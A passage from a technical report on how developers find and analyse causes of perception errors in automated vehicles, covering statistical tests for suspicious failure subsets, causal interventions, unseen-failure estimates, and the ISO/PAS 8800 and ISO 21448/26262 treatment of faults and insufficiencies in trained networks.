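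Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, try to combine the strengths of both approaches by having language models propose the descriptions. One model suggests what might make a task difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and further ideas come from image captions. A vision-language model then rates how well each object fits each description. The software keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

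To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a collection of hard cases from more than 12,000 public images. Experts studied the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 kinds of difficulty. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to 21 more kinds for a segmentation task. For object detection, the method's ten top-ranked results had a precision of 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for the best earlier method.

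That figure is probably too optimistic for a real search. Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the defined groups with correct answers, so the collection has none of the stray errors that a search must distinguish from systematic ones. Their usual check also takes the steepest rise in errors over many small ranges, some with as few as five objects, which makes it easier for a steep rise to appear by chance. They also offer a stricter check based on a significance test.

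Hard-scene collections also do not help to estimate how often a car will meet a condition, P(T) in the probability chain for harm, because their creators choose the scenes for their difficulty. They do help to estimate how often a detector fails when the condition is present, P(O | T). The same limit applies to PeSOTIF, a 2023 collection of rare traffic scenes that *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) cites.

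### Testing a suspicious subset

Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of the pedestrians in a large test set, but 12 of the 200 who are pushing a bicycle. That is 6 percent, or three times the average. If people with bicycles were no harder to detect than others, the expected number of misses would be 4, and the probability of at least 12 would be

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ<sub>k=12…200</sub> C(200, k) × 0.02<sup>k</sup> × 0.98<sup>200−k</sup> ≈ 0.0008,

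where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 200 pedestrians. This p-value is just under 0.001. It would be strong evidence if the engineers had suspected bicycles from the start and tested nothing else.

But a search program tests many subsets, and sixteen yes-or-no attributes, taken singly and in pairs, give 512. If 500 independent subsets of this size all had a true miss rate of 2 percent, the chance that at least one would have 12 or more misses would be about one in three. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. The limit for 500 subsets is then 0.0001. The bicycle result doesn't meet this limit, which would have required 14 misses.

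Bicycles may still be a triggering condition, because the correction is strict and a real weakness in a small subset can easily fail to meet it. The sensible next step is to collect 200 new recordings of people with bicycles and test only this hypothesis, so that the limit is again 0.05. Eight misses would be enough to meet that limit, and if the true miss rate is 6 percent, the new test has a 92 percent chance of finding at least eight.

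The calculation treats the 200 pedestrians as independent, so successive frames of the same person have to count as one observation. Patel and Jung counted whole recordings for the same reason.

### Correlation and cause

Even a weakness that passes the test on new data may have a different cause from the one in its description. The following constructed figures are for a detector that misses 6 percent of pedestrians at night and 1 percent by day, whatever they wear:

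| | Dark clothing | Light clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at night | 48 of 800 | 12 of 200 |
| Missed by day | 2 of 200 | 8 of 800 |
| Missed in total | 50 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |

The miss rate is 5 percent for people in dark clothing and 2 percent for people in light clothing, but only because the people in dark clothing mostly appear at night. Collecting more daytime images of dark clothing would therefore gain the developer nothing. Comparing the two rates separately for day and night shows that clothing is not the cause, but this comparison is possible only because someone recorded the time of day.

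The same problem affects real results. Patel and Jung found that 42 percent of the cars their detector reported in rain were false detections, compared with 33 percent in clear weather. But the rainy recordings came from different places with different traffic, so Patel and Jung don't attribute the increase to rain. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that poor performance on a small subset of the data may reflect a correlation rather than a cause. Their results for skin and clothing colour came from datasets with many night or grey scenes, so the lighting could have contributed.

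Testers can settle the question with an intervention, in which they choose what the pedestrian wears and keep everything else the same, rather than comparing people who happen to wear different clothes. In causal notation, they measure P(miss | do(dark clothing)) instead of P(miss | dark clothing). Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, shows that an intervention in a Bayesian network removes all arrows that lead to the variable and sets its value directly. The time of day then no longer affects the clothing, so it can't create a false connection between clothing and misses.

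Suppose testers record 100 street crossings twice each, once with reflective strips on the pedestrian and once without, in random order. In 82 pairs, the detector gives the same result both times. In 15, it misses the pedestrian only with the strips, and in 3, only without them. If the strips had no effect, the 18 differing pairs should split about evenly, and the probability of 15 or more being misses only with the strips is about 0.004. This is good evidence that the strips cause misses at these crossings.

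The IIHS tests were an intervention of this kind on whole cars. They showed that the strips kept the Honda and the Mazda from braking, but not why. Engineers can find a triggering condition without knowing the underlying insufficiency, but they usually need to know it to choose the right remedy.

Altering recordings takes fewer resources. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways: brightening, darkening, image noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a partly covered sensor. They gave the clips to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that plans a path from camera images and explains it in words. They compared the planned paths for the original and altered clips and found that all seven changes had an effect.

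Priyadershi and colleagues also tried to recover these causes with an algorithm that infers a causal diagram from a table of data. At a strict significance level, it linked only brightness, darkness and noise to the planned path. At a looser level it also linked fog, but it never linked the other three. An arrow missing from such a diagram is therefore weak evidence that a condition is harmless. They also tried to infer from the model's behaviour which alteration was present, and were right in 30.4 percent of cases, slightly below the 30.8 percent they would have achieved by always naming the most common alteration.

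Artificial rain in an altered image may not affect a network in the same way as real rain. The recorded car also can't respond to the model's mistakes, so a condition that passes this test is still only a potential triggering condition.

In a simulator, engineers can change one condition and let the car keep driving. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* stores each generated layout with its measured result so that others can reproduce the failure. One failed layout doesn't identify the triggering condition. If it contains both clutter and a narrow passage, engineers have to remove each in turn and rerun the simulation. The triggering condition may also depend on the scenario. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that driving models tolerate different amounts of sensor noise in different scenarios, and that the scenarios with the highest tolerance are not those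 with the fewest severe failures. A single noise limit for the whole ODD would therefore be misleading.

### Triggering conditions nobody has seen

All of these searches need at least a few failures to sort or compare. If a car has met n pedestrians and detected every one in time, the record still puts an upper limit on the failure rate per encounter, r. As in ISO's example of false braking, the limit follows from the probability of no failures in n encounters, which is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. With 95 percent confidence, r is below about 3/n, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 encounters without a failure.

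The bound covers all triggering conditions together, including those nobody has imagined, but it requires a lot of data. Patel and Jung calculate that it takes at least 299 independent recordings without an error to show that a rate is below 1 percent. The part of the nuScenes dataset they used has 150 recordings, only 24 of them in daytime rain. Even if none of those 24 had an error, that would not be enough to show that the rate in rain is below about 12 percent.

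The bound also assumes that the encounters are independent and representative of later driving, that the detector stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure. Even if all of this holds, testing can fail to reveal a rare condition. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears something that always causes a miss, there is a 74 percent chance that 3,000 encounters will include no such pedestrian. A fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day would meet about 100 such pedestrians in that time.

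Developers can use the failures they have collected to estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If engineers have sorted 1,000 failures into types and 80 of these types occur exactly once, the estimate is 80/1,000, or 8 percent.

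Removing one of the 1,000 failures at random and treating it as the next to occur shows why. Its type would be new only if no other failure of that type remained, which is true for 80 of the 1,000. If failures occur in 2 percent of encounters, a new type will appear in about 0.16 percent of encounters, or one in 625.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the underlying model as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. Applied to a car, this model assumes that failures are independent and that the probability of each type never changes. Both assumptions are questionable. One foggy week can produce many related failures. Retraining the detector changes which types occur, so the count has to start again. If the tests didn't cover winter, the 8 percent doesn't include failures caused by winter conditions.

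The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort failures into types. It is zero if they put every failure into the single type "missed pedestrian", and 100 percent if they treat every failure as unique. A useful rule is to put two failures in the same type only if the same measure would prevent both. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimate to include conditions that have occurred in the data, but too rarely for a reliable measurement. This suits triggering conditions well, because engineers can learn little more about a detector's miss rate from three recordings of reflective strips than from none.

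The Good–Turing figure is an estimate, not an upper limit. Developers are also likely to calculate it repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence limit invalid because they may stop at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet. To test whether the probability of a new type of failure is still at least 10 percent per trial, a gambler starts with one unit of money. With the highest stake, the money grows by 10 percent after each trial without a new type of failure and shrinks by 90 percent after each trial with one.

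If the true probability is at least 10 percent, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the gambler does reach 20, the developer can stop with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 10 percent, however often anyone checked the results. A run of 32 trials without a new type would be enough, compared with 29 in a test whose length the developer fixed in advance. The full method averages over many stakes and starting times, because new types are common at first and early losses would otherwise delay the result.

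Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the probability of a new type was below 10 percent. The calculated limit stayed above the true value throughout in 97.3 percent of repetitions; the target was 95 percent. The method also works if testers deliberately overrepresent some conditions, such as night driving, but they must know by how much. This is difficult when nobody has measured how often a condition occurs on the road.

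None of these estimates accounts for severity. A new type of failure might be detecting a parked car half a second late, or never detecting a child. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample can cause unlimited damage.

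## How ISO/PAS 8800 describes the causes of AI errors

A developer who finds that reflective strips make a detector miss pedestrians knows the triggering condition and the output insufficiency. ISO 21448 attributes the miss to a functional insufficiency of the detector, but the developer still has to find the cause of that insufficiency. The training images may have shown too few people wearing the strips, annotators may have labelled them wrongly, or the network may be too small. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds a causal model for tracing such insufficiencies to their causes. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements for the AI system and to choose measures that reduce the risk.

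ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. An engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance doesn't need this awareness, so only ISO/PAS 8800 applies to its AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) combines ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262, but not ISO 21448, for software that estimates a battery's remaining charge.

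ISO distinguishes an AI system from the AI model inside it. The AI system of a pedestrian detector might consist of a program that adjusts the camera image, the trained network (the AI model), and a program that discards detections with low confidence scores.

### The cause-and-effect chain

In Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted by Priyadershi and colleagues, an "AI triggering condition" activates a fault or functional insufficiency, which results in an AI error. The error can propagate from one component through the AI system.

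Suppose a pedestrian in reflective strips crosses the road at night, and the network gives the person a confidence score of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.9. The next program, working as designed, discards every detection that scores below 0.5, so the object list that leaves the AI system doesn't contain the pedestrian. A threshold of 0.2 would have kept the pedestrian on the list, probably along with more false detections.

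An AI error can have more kinds of cause than an output insufficiency in ISO 21448, which always comes from a functional insufficiency. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, distinguishes AI errors caused by functional insufficiencies of the learned component from those caused by hardware failures or systematic faults in the computer that runs it. The example covers only the functional insufficiencies.

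*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had already made this distinction. It builds on a general model of dependable computing by Avizienis and colleagues, in which a fault causes an error in a system's internal state, which may lead to a failure of the system's service. The 2022 model adds a post-processing step that can detect or compensate for a network's errors. Its examples of underlying causes include a lack of certain classes of training data and the difficulty of explaining a network's results, which limits both the post-processing and the search for causes.

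### Root causes in a pedestrian detector

Clause 6.7.2 classifies root causes. A root cause is the shortcoming in data, model, process or operation that leads to an error. The invented examples below are organized by stage of development rather than by ISO's classes.

| Stage | Possible root cause | How engineers could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Nobody asked for images of people in reflective strips | Read the dataset requirements |
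| Data collection | The team asked for such images but recorded too few | Count them |
| Labelling | Annotators overlooked people whose outline was unclear | Have other people label a sample again |
| Model and training | The network shrinks the image until a distant person covers only a few pixels | Train and test a version with a higher resolution |
| Transfer to the car | The car's computer runs the network with less precise numbers | Run the same images on both computers |
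| Operation | A new kind of clothing becomes popular after the car goes on sale | Compare recent recordings with the training data |

In every row the car misses a pedestrian, but the causes need different remedies. More training images won't help if annotators keep overlooking the people in them, and retraining is the wrong response if the network works on the development computer and fails only in the car. For that last problem, Hawkins lists a requirement that developers must identify the differences between the two computing environments and evaluate how they could affect safety.

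Several root causes can also act together. The testing company UL Solutions gives the example of an insufficient specification that leads to a training dataset without a certain kind of animal. The car may then fail to detect that animal. UL Solutions treats this as a specification insufficiency, although a gap in the data doesn't always fit clearly into that category.

### Errors that matter for safety

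Clause 6.7.3 classifies errors by their impact on safety, which is separate from whether the network missed an object, detected one that wasn't there or put it in the wrong class. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement, for example, matters less than missing one in the car's path. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, make a similar distinction for a camera system that finds lane markings. They consider a missed marking, or a false one close to the car, more dangerous than a false one farther away, because either is more likely to make the car drift out of its lane.

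The impact also depends on how long the error lasts and whether another sensor can compensate for it. Engineers therefore need information about the rest of the car to decide which of the network's errors are dangerous and to set requirements for the network.

### From a vehicle requirement to limits on the network

A requirement that the car must not hit pedestrians is too general for the people who train its detector. Under Clause 9.5, developers refine it by defining the input space more precisely, restricting how often output insufficiencies may occur, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Hawkins divides the input space into the road conditions the system has to handle and the technical form of its input, such as image resolution.

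Each refined requirement must have a documented reason. According to Hawkins's summary, developers must trace it to a safety requirement for the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario, a triggering condition or a possible root cause of an insufficiency. For example, the requirement "The detector shall find pedestrians in reflective strips at night" could trace back to the IIHS tests. If the finished AI system meets a requirement only in part of the input space, such as daylight, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team can then add a sensor or restrict the ODD.

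Hawkins's example is a neural detector for stop signs. The vehicle analysis sets a maximum number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers use this limit and the car's braking ability to derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign within 80 m in 95 percent of frames. They also limit false detections and require the detector to locate signs to within 1.2 m. They give the network's developers a single requirement that combines all three, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

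Average precision is the area under a detector's precision-recall curve, which engineers plot by varying the confidence threshold. Recall is the share of real signs the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are right. Since precision can't be higher than 1, the area can't be larger than the highest recall. But a detector that finds the sign in only 90 percent of frames, with no false detections, still reaches 0.90. It would meet the requirement for the network but miss twice as many frames as the original requirement allows. Hawkins calls for a justification that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but a separate minimum recall, measured at the threshold the car will use, would be safer.

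If the 95 percent figure is an average over all signs, it also allows misses to cluster on a few of them. The requirement should apply to each sign or limit the number of consecutive misses.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) derives requirements for a system that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-free driving is permitted. It starts from a general requirement to check this with diverse sensing methods, then uses safety properties, a hazard analysis and known insufficiencies to derive nine detailed requirements. For example, the loss of accuracy must stay below 1 percent when the satellite position is off by up to 5 m, and the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the confidence score falls below 0.80.

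One of the nine shows why such numbers need checking against each other. It requires at least 99 percent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The system calculates its confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99 percent accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, but the other limit allows only one. To meet both, the developers would have to achieve about 99.9994 percent accuracy. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept. It illustrates the steps, but a real project would have to justify every value.

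### Safety analysis of the dataset

In a learned component, a gap in the data can have the same effect as a missing line of code in a program. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance. At several points in this life cycle, developers look for dataset insufficiencies and their root causes, and assess whether these insufficiencies could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies, and trace each dataset requirement to the AI safety requirement it supports.

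The safety-related properties of a dataset include completeness and representativeness. Hawkins uses completeness to mean that the data contain all the relevant conditions. A dataset is representative, in the usual statistical sense, if conditions occur in it about as often as on the road. These two properties can conflict. If one night-time pedestrian in 2,000 wears reflective strips, a representative dataset of 20,000 night-time pedestrians will contain about ten who wear them, which is probably too few to train or test a network on. Adding another 1,000 gives the network more examples to learn from, but raises their share of the data from 0.05 percent to almost 5 percent. An overall miss rate measured on this dataset would no longer apply to the road unless the developer corrected for the difference.

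The simplest solution is to use separate datasets for separate purposes. Hawkins wants roughly equal numbers of each sign in the training data but warns against balancing the verification data. People who didn't develop the model create the verification data and add difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light, which make the test more demanding but less representative.

Completeness is also hard to achieve. The stop-sign example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of every combination for each of the dataset's 43 types of sign would require 74,304 images, but the dataset has only about 52,000. Some combinations can't occur, and the requirement asks only for viable ones, but the team would still have to decide which matter most.

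The analysis Hawkins describes found three problems in this dataset. The images came from Germany although the car was to drive in Britain, so the team removed signs that British roads don't have. Some wildlife warning signs were too rare, so the team merged them into one class. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. The verification data also contain synthetic images where real ones were unavailable, so the network could do well in training and verification and still fail in real heavy rain. Even a few real recordings of heavy rain would be a valuable check.

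### Tracing one missed pedestrian

Engineers could use the chain after an incident. In a hypothetical example, a car fails to brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, and the engineers have the recordings.

1. **Object list.** The list contains no pedestrian for 50 frames, although the person is clearly visible in the camera image. The camera is therefore not the problem.
2. **AI system.** The network gave the pedestrian a score of 0.3, and the next program discarded the detection because it was below 0.5. The same images produce the same score on the development computer, so a fault in the car's computer is unlikely.
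3. **Model.** The engineers edit the strips out of the images and change nothing else. The score rises to 0.9, which suggests that the strips activate an insufficiency of the network.
4. **Dataset.** Only ten of the 20,000 night-time pedestrians in the training data wear strips. All ten have correct labels.
5. **Dataset requirements.** They ask for dark and light clothing at night but don't mention reflective material.
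6. **AI safety requirements.** They demand that the detector recognise pedestrians in all common clothing, including reflective clothing. Nobody turned this part into a dataset requirement.

The missing dataset requirement is now the most plausible root cause, but the engineers haven't yet shown that it caused the miss, because the network might have failed even with many more examples. To find out, they can train two versions, one with 1,000 additional images of people wearing strips and one with 1,000 additional images of other pedestrians at night. If only the first version recognises people wearing strips in new recordings, the gap in the data was probably the cause. If neither does, the engineers should look at the network's size or image resolution. If both do, the network needed more night-time images in general.

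In step 3, an explanation tool can suggest what to test next, but it doesn't replace the test. SHAP, a popular one, ranks the features of an input by how much they contributed to a model's result. Priyadershi and colleagues tested it in their experiment with altered driving clips. In one clip, changing the brightness moved the end of the planned path by 32 m, but SHAP ranked that change eighth, behind features of the path and the scenario. SHAP ranked the actual alteration in the top five in 53 percent of similar failures in which the model's verbal explanation didn't change.

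Priyadershi and colleagues go further and argue that the specification's clauses on safety analysis require a directed chain from cause to effect, which a ranked list can't provide, however accurate. They acknowledge that their argument depends on reading "causal" in the strict sense, as the effect of an intervention, and that the text allows other readings.

### The objection about missing targets

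All of these steps assume that someone has already decided how often the detector may fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assessed its first level 3 system, a function for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and objects to this assumption in ISO/PAS 8800. The specification assumes that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates or similar targets and assigned these to the AI component. They are supposed to do this under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but ISO 26262 is hard to apply to components that always have some remaining error rate, and ISO 21448 is vague about how to derive a target rate.

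The framework illustrates the problem with a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. No perception system can do this every time, so the requirement needs a permitted failure rate, and developers have to derive that rate from the vehicle-level risk. This is easier at level 2, where the driver can correct many errors. A developer might accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in road tests. From level 3 up, the driver is only a limited fallback and the permitted rates are far lower.

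As the objection assumes, the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard and risk analysis, which it leaves to vehicle-level standards. This division is reasonable, since an acceptable number of injuries doesn't depend on whether the detector is a neural network, but it helps only if the other standards supply the targets. The gap is older than the specification. *The Missing Link* had already objected that safety cases for perception components lacked an argument connecting the component's performance to the system's safety requirements.

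Shahbeigi and colleagues show that such targets can be derived, at least on paper. Their system keeps a car in its lane at 31 m/s (112 km/h). They allow it to leave the safe area with a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour and assign about half of this to perception. The error in the estimated lane position may exceed 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames. From this they derive that the network needs a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

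The weak point is the step from a run of 143 frames to a single frame. The run must have a probability below 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and the permitted error rate per frame depends almost entirely on how errors cluster:

| Assumption about wrong frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 86 percent |
| The error probability rises by 5 percent with every frame | 2.7 percent |
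| One wrong frame means that all 143 are wrong | 0.00000006 percent |

Shahbeigi and colleagues use the 5 percent rise. Multiplying the 143 probabilities does give their limit of 2.7 percent, but the values from the 76th frame on are greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. This mistake makes the limit stricter than it should be under their assumption. They then relax the limit, citing other safeguards and validation results, and set the minimum accuracy at 0.889, which allows errors in 11.1 percent of frames. They recognise that a blind spot can make the network fail with certainty, and that developers must eliminate such failures because no probability target can control them.

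Their study therefore only partly answers the objection. It connects the risk of the whole vehicle to a number that a network's developers can test, but that number is only as accurate as the assumption about clustering. Developers can't measure the clustering until they have a detector, so they can't set a final target at the start.

Abbaspour and colleagues propose a loop that takes this into account. Developers measure the network's performance, estimate the resulting risk for the vehicle and compare it with the target, for example one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This way, developers don't have to guess the right threshold in advance. But demonstrating the target directly with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million km without an event, and they would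 have to repeat much of this after each change.

The BMW framework reduces the testing needed by examining components separately and calculating their combined risk. In its simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The probability that at least two fail in the same encounter is then about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The example assumes that the sensors fail independently, which may not be true in fog.

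### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026. ISO abandoned two preliminary projects that would have divided the specification into parts. On 7 October 2026, it registered Part 1 of a new series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as a full International Standard rather than a PAS. Part 1 will define the terms and concepts for all later parts.

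The 2024 specification addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour "due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, while the published scope of the new series mentions only "AI errors". Clause 6.7.1 of the 2024 text already uses this term for the result of an activated fault or insufficiency. But ISO hasn't yet published the definitions for the series, so it is unknown whether "AI errors" will cover exactly the same three categories. Until then, developers who use the term in a safety document should state whether it includes errors caused by hardware failures.

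## Faults and insufficiencies in trained networks

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people because it was poorly trained. The network computes exactly what its weights specify, which suggests an insufficiency under ISO 21448. But the poor training, like a software bug, has a definite cause in development, which suggests a systematic fault under ISO 26262.

ISO acknowledges that both readings are possible, but separates faults from insufficiencies because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers only faults that make the car deviate from it. A performance insufficiency can also be a deviation, but it differs from a fault in the reason for the shortfall. The earlier detector, which reached only 20 m instead of the required 30 m, didn't meet its specification, even if nobody made a mistake.

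ISO 21448's definition of intended behaviour allows for the inherent limits of the technology. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 may therefore behave as intended if no available detector does better. This leaves the developer some freedom to decide which errors are inherent.

Before ISO 21448 existed, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counted defects in a network's structure, learning algorithm or training set as faults and recommended special tools for finding them. Later work mostly treats such defects as sources of insufficiency. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) places them in an "otherwise fault-free system". *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) attributes output insufficiencies to limits in how engineers trained or specified the AI rather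 than to a software bug. Czarnecki and Kuwajima take a middle position, arguing that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both deal with component insufficiencies, but that ISO 26262 doesn't cover those of AI components well enough.

Whether an error is classed as a systematic fault or a functional insufficiency affects how much error a developer may accept. According to O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, the consensus in functional safety is to analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. Developers estimate how often a chip will fail, but they don't set a permitted rate of software bugs. Hardly any detector could comply if every missed pedestrian were evidence of a systematic fault. But treating every defect as an insufficiency would let a developer leave a known bug in place as long as the measured risk stayed acceptable.

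### Five cases

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 has a test for distinguishing faults from insufficiencies in a trained network. A workable test is whether people and tools carried out the development plan correctly and the car runs the resulting network unchanged. If not, there is a fault; if so, but the network still makes dangerous errors, it has an insufficiency.

| Case | Classification | Reason |
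|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in stored weights | Fault | The weights in the car differ from those the developer released |
| Bug in the labelling script | Fault in the script, arguably an insufficiency in the network | The script did the wrong thing, but the network learned correctly from the labels it got |
| Error from compressing the network for the car's chip | Fault or insufficiency | The converter may have a bug, or it may have rounded as intended |
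| Training stopped too early | Usually an insufficiency | The engineers chose when to stop, unless the training ended by accident |
| Correctly trained network that misses rare objects | Insufficiency | Everyone followed the plan and the car runs the result |

Radiation or a worn memory cell can flip a bit in a stored weight. If the weight is 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, while flipping the last bit of its fraction changes it by only 0.00000006. Both are random hardware faults, which ISO 26262 covers. Error-correcting memory or a checksum helps, but more training images don't. Salay and colleagues call similar defects only "apparent" machine-learning faults, because they affect the computer or program that runs the network and could affect any other software too.

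A flipped bit may cause misses in some scenes but not others, so it can look like an insufficiency that a triggering condition activates. Running the same images through the released weights on another computer distinguishes the two.

Suppose a labelling script should ignore pedestrians less than 20 pixels tall, but a typing error makes it ignore those under 40. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall appears less than 40 pixels tall beyond about 43 m, so the network learns to treat adults at that distance as background. With the braking values from the earlier pedestrian example, a car at 100 km/h needs about 54 m to stop, so it would recognise them too late to stop before reaching them.

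The typing error that set the 40-pixel limit in the script is a systematic fault in a development tool. If an engineer had chosen the limit deliberately, the labels and weights would be identical and the network would miss the same pedestrians, but the cause would be an inadequate dataset requirement. Calling the network itself insufficient is therefore defensible in both cases. After the typing error, the developer has to correct the script, relabel the images and retrain the network whatever the measured risk, because nobody intended the limit.

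Many chips run a network faster when it is compressed from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the integers between −127 and 127, each step is about 0.008, so a weight of 0.003 rounds to zero. Thousands of such roundings can make a detector less accurate. ISO lists limited computing performance as an example of a performance insufficiency, so this loss of accuracy fits ISO 21448.

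A converter can also contain a bug, which is a systematic fault. For example, it might let an intermediate result of 130 wrap around to −126 instead of capping it at 127, turning strong evidence for a pedestrian into strong evidence against one. Engineers can distinguish a bug from the effects of rounding by simulating the intended rounding on a development computer. If the car's output matches the simulation, the conversion worked as specified and any remaining loss of accuracy is an insufficiency.

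If the developer permitted compression to reduce a network's recall by one percentage point and it loses three, the loss can reasonably be classed as either an insufficiency or a fault. The chip may not allow a smaller loss, which suggests an insufficiency. But someone also released a component that failed its requirement, which is a mistake in the development process.

Stopping training too early can be an insufficiency or a systematic fault, depending on the cause. Engineers often stop training deliberately before the error on the training images reaches its minimum, because further training can make a network fit incidental details of those images. If they misjudge when to stop, the network has a higher error rate than necessary, which is an insufficiency. If the plan required 100 passes through the data but the computer crashed after 40 and a script released the last saved version as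 final, that is a systematic fault, even if the weights are the same as in the deliberate case.

Engineers need the training log to tell whether a problem in a trained network is a fault or an insufficiency, because they can't tell by inspecting the weights. As Salay and colleagues point out, training can give a different result each time even with the same data, so there is no single correct set of weights to compare with.

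**Rare objects.** A detector trained without examples of people carrying mattresses may miss such a person even if the labels, training and conversion were all correct. ISO's table of causes assigns insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. The omission could also be classed as a planning mistake, but any object that nobody thought of would then become a fault in hindsight. A training set is always incomplete, and dangerous situations are often the rarest in it. Whether the insufficiency lies in the specification or in the network's capability is a separate question within ISO 21448.

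Sensors raise similar problems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts them by root cause, assigning most hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental effects such as multipath reflections to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense involves both standards, and miscalibration through ageing may fall under either. In such cases it is safest to apply both standards by correcting the defect and then measuring the errors that remain.

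### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the distinction between malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system, and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. The introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft named Part 4 (system development), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes) as the relevant parts of ISO 26262, while the published introduction refers to the whole series.

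Hawkins summarises one requirement as applying ISO 26262 to random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". The word "classic" is useful because it allows for other defects, which come from data or training and don't resemble a programming error. The flipped bit and the converter bug are clearly classic. The bug in the labelling script is harder to classify because it affects the car only through what the network learned.

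ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses for both aspects of that case. Clause 15 deals with confidence in the tools and frameworks that engineers use to develop a model, and Clause 11 deals with the dataset. A team could find the typing error by testing the script or by noticing that distant pedestrians have no labels. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes this as a shift of the safety focus from implementation to data and tooling. But ISO states in the specification's scope that it gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. If a second network had labelled the pedestrians, its errors could be insufficiencies too, and testing it like an ordinary script wouldn't be enough.

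*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes a further division by component. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole. ISO 26262 still covers everything outside the AI system, as well as the parts of it that aren't models, such as a program that resizes the camera image. This division helps to assign tasks, but it doesn't identify the cause of an error. A flipped bit can corrupt a model, and a resizing program without bugs can make a distant pedestrian too small in the image for the network to recognise.

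ISO notes that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology. One example might be a decision tree small enough for an engineer to read every branch.

### The gap analysis and the software unit

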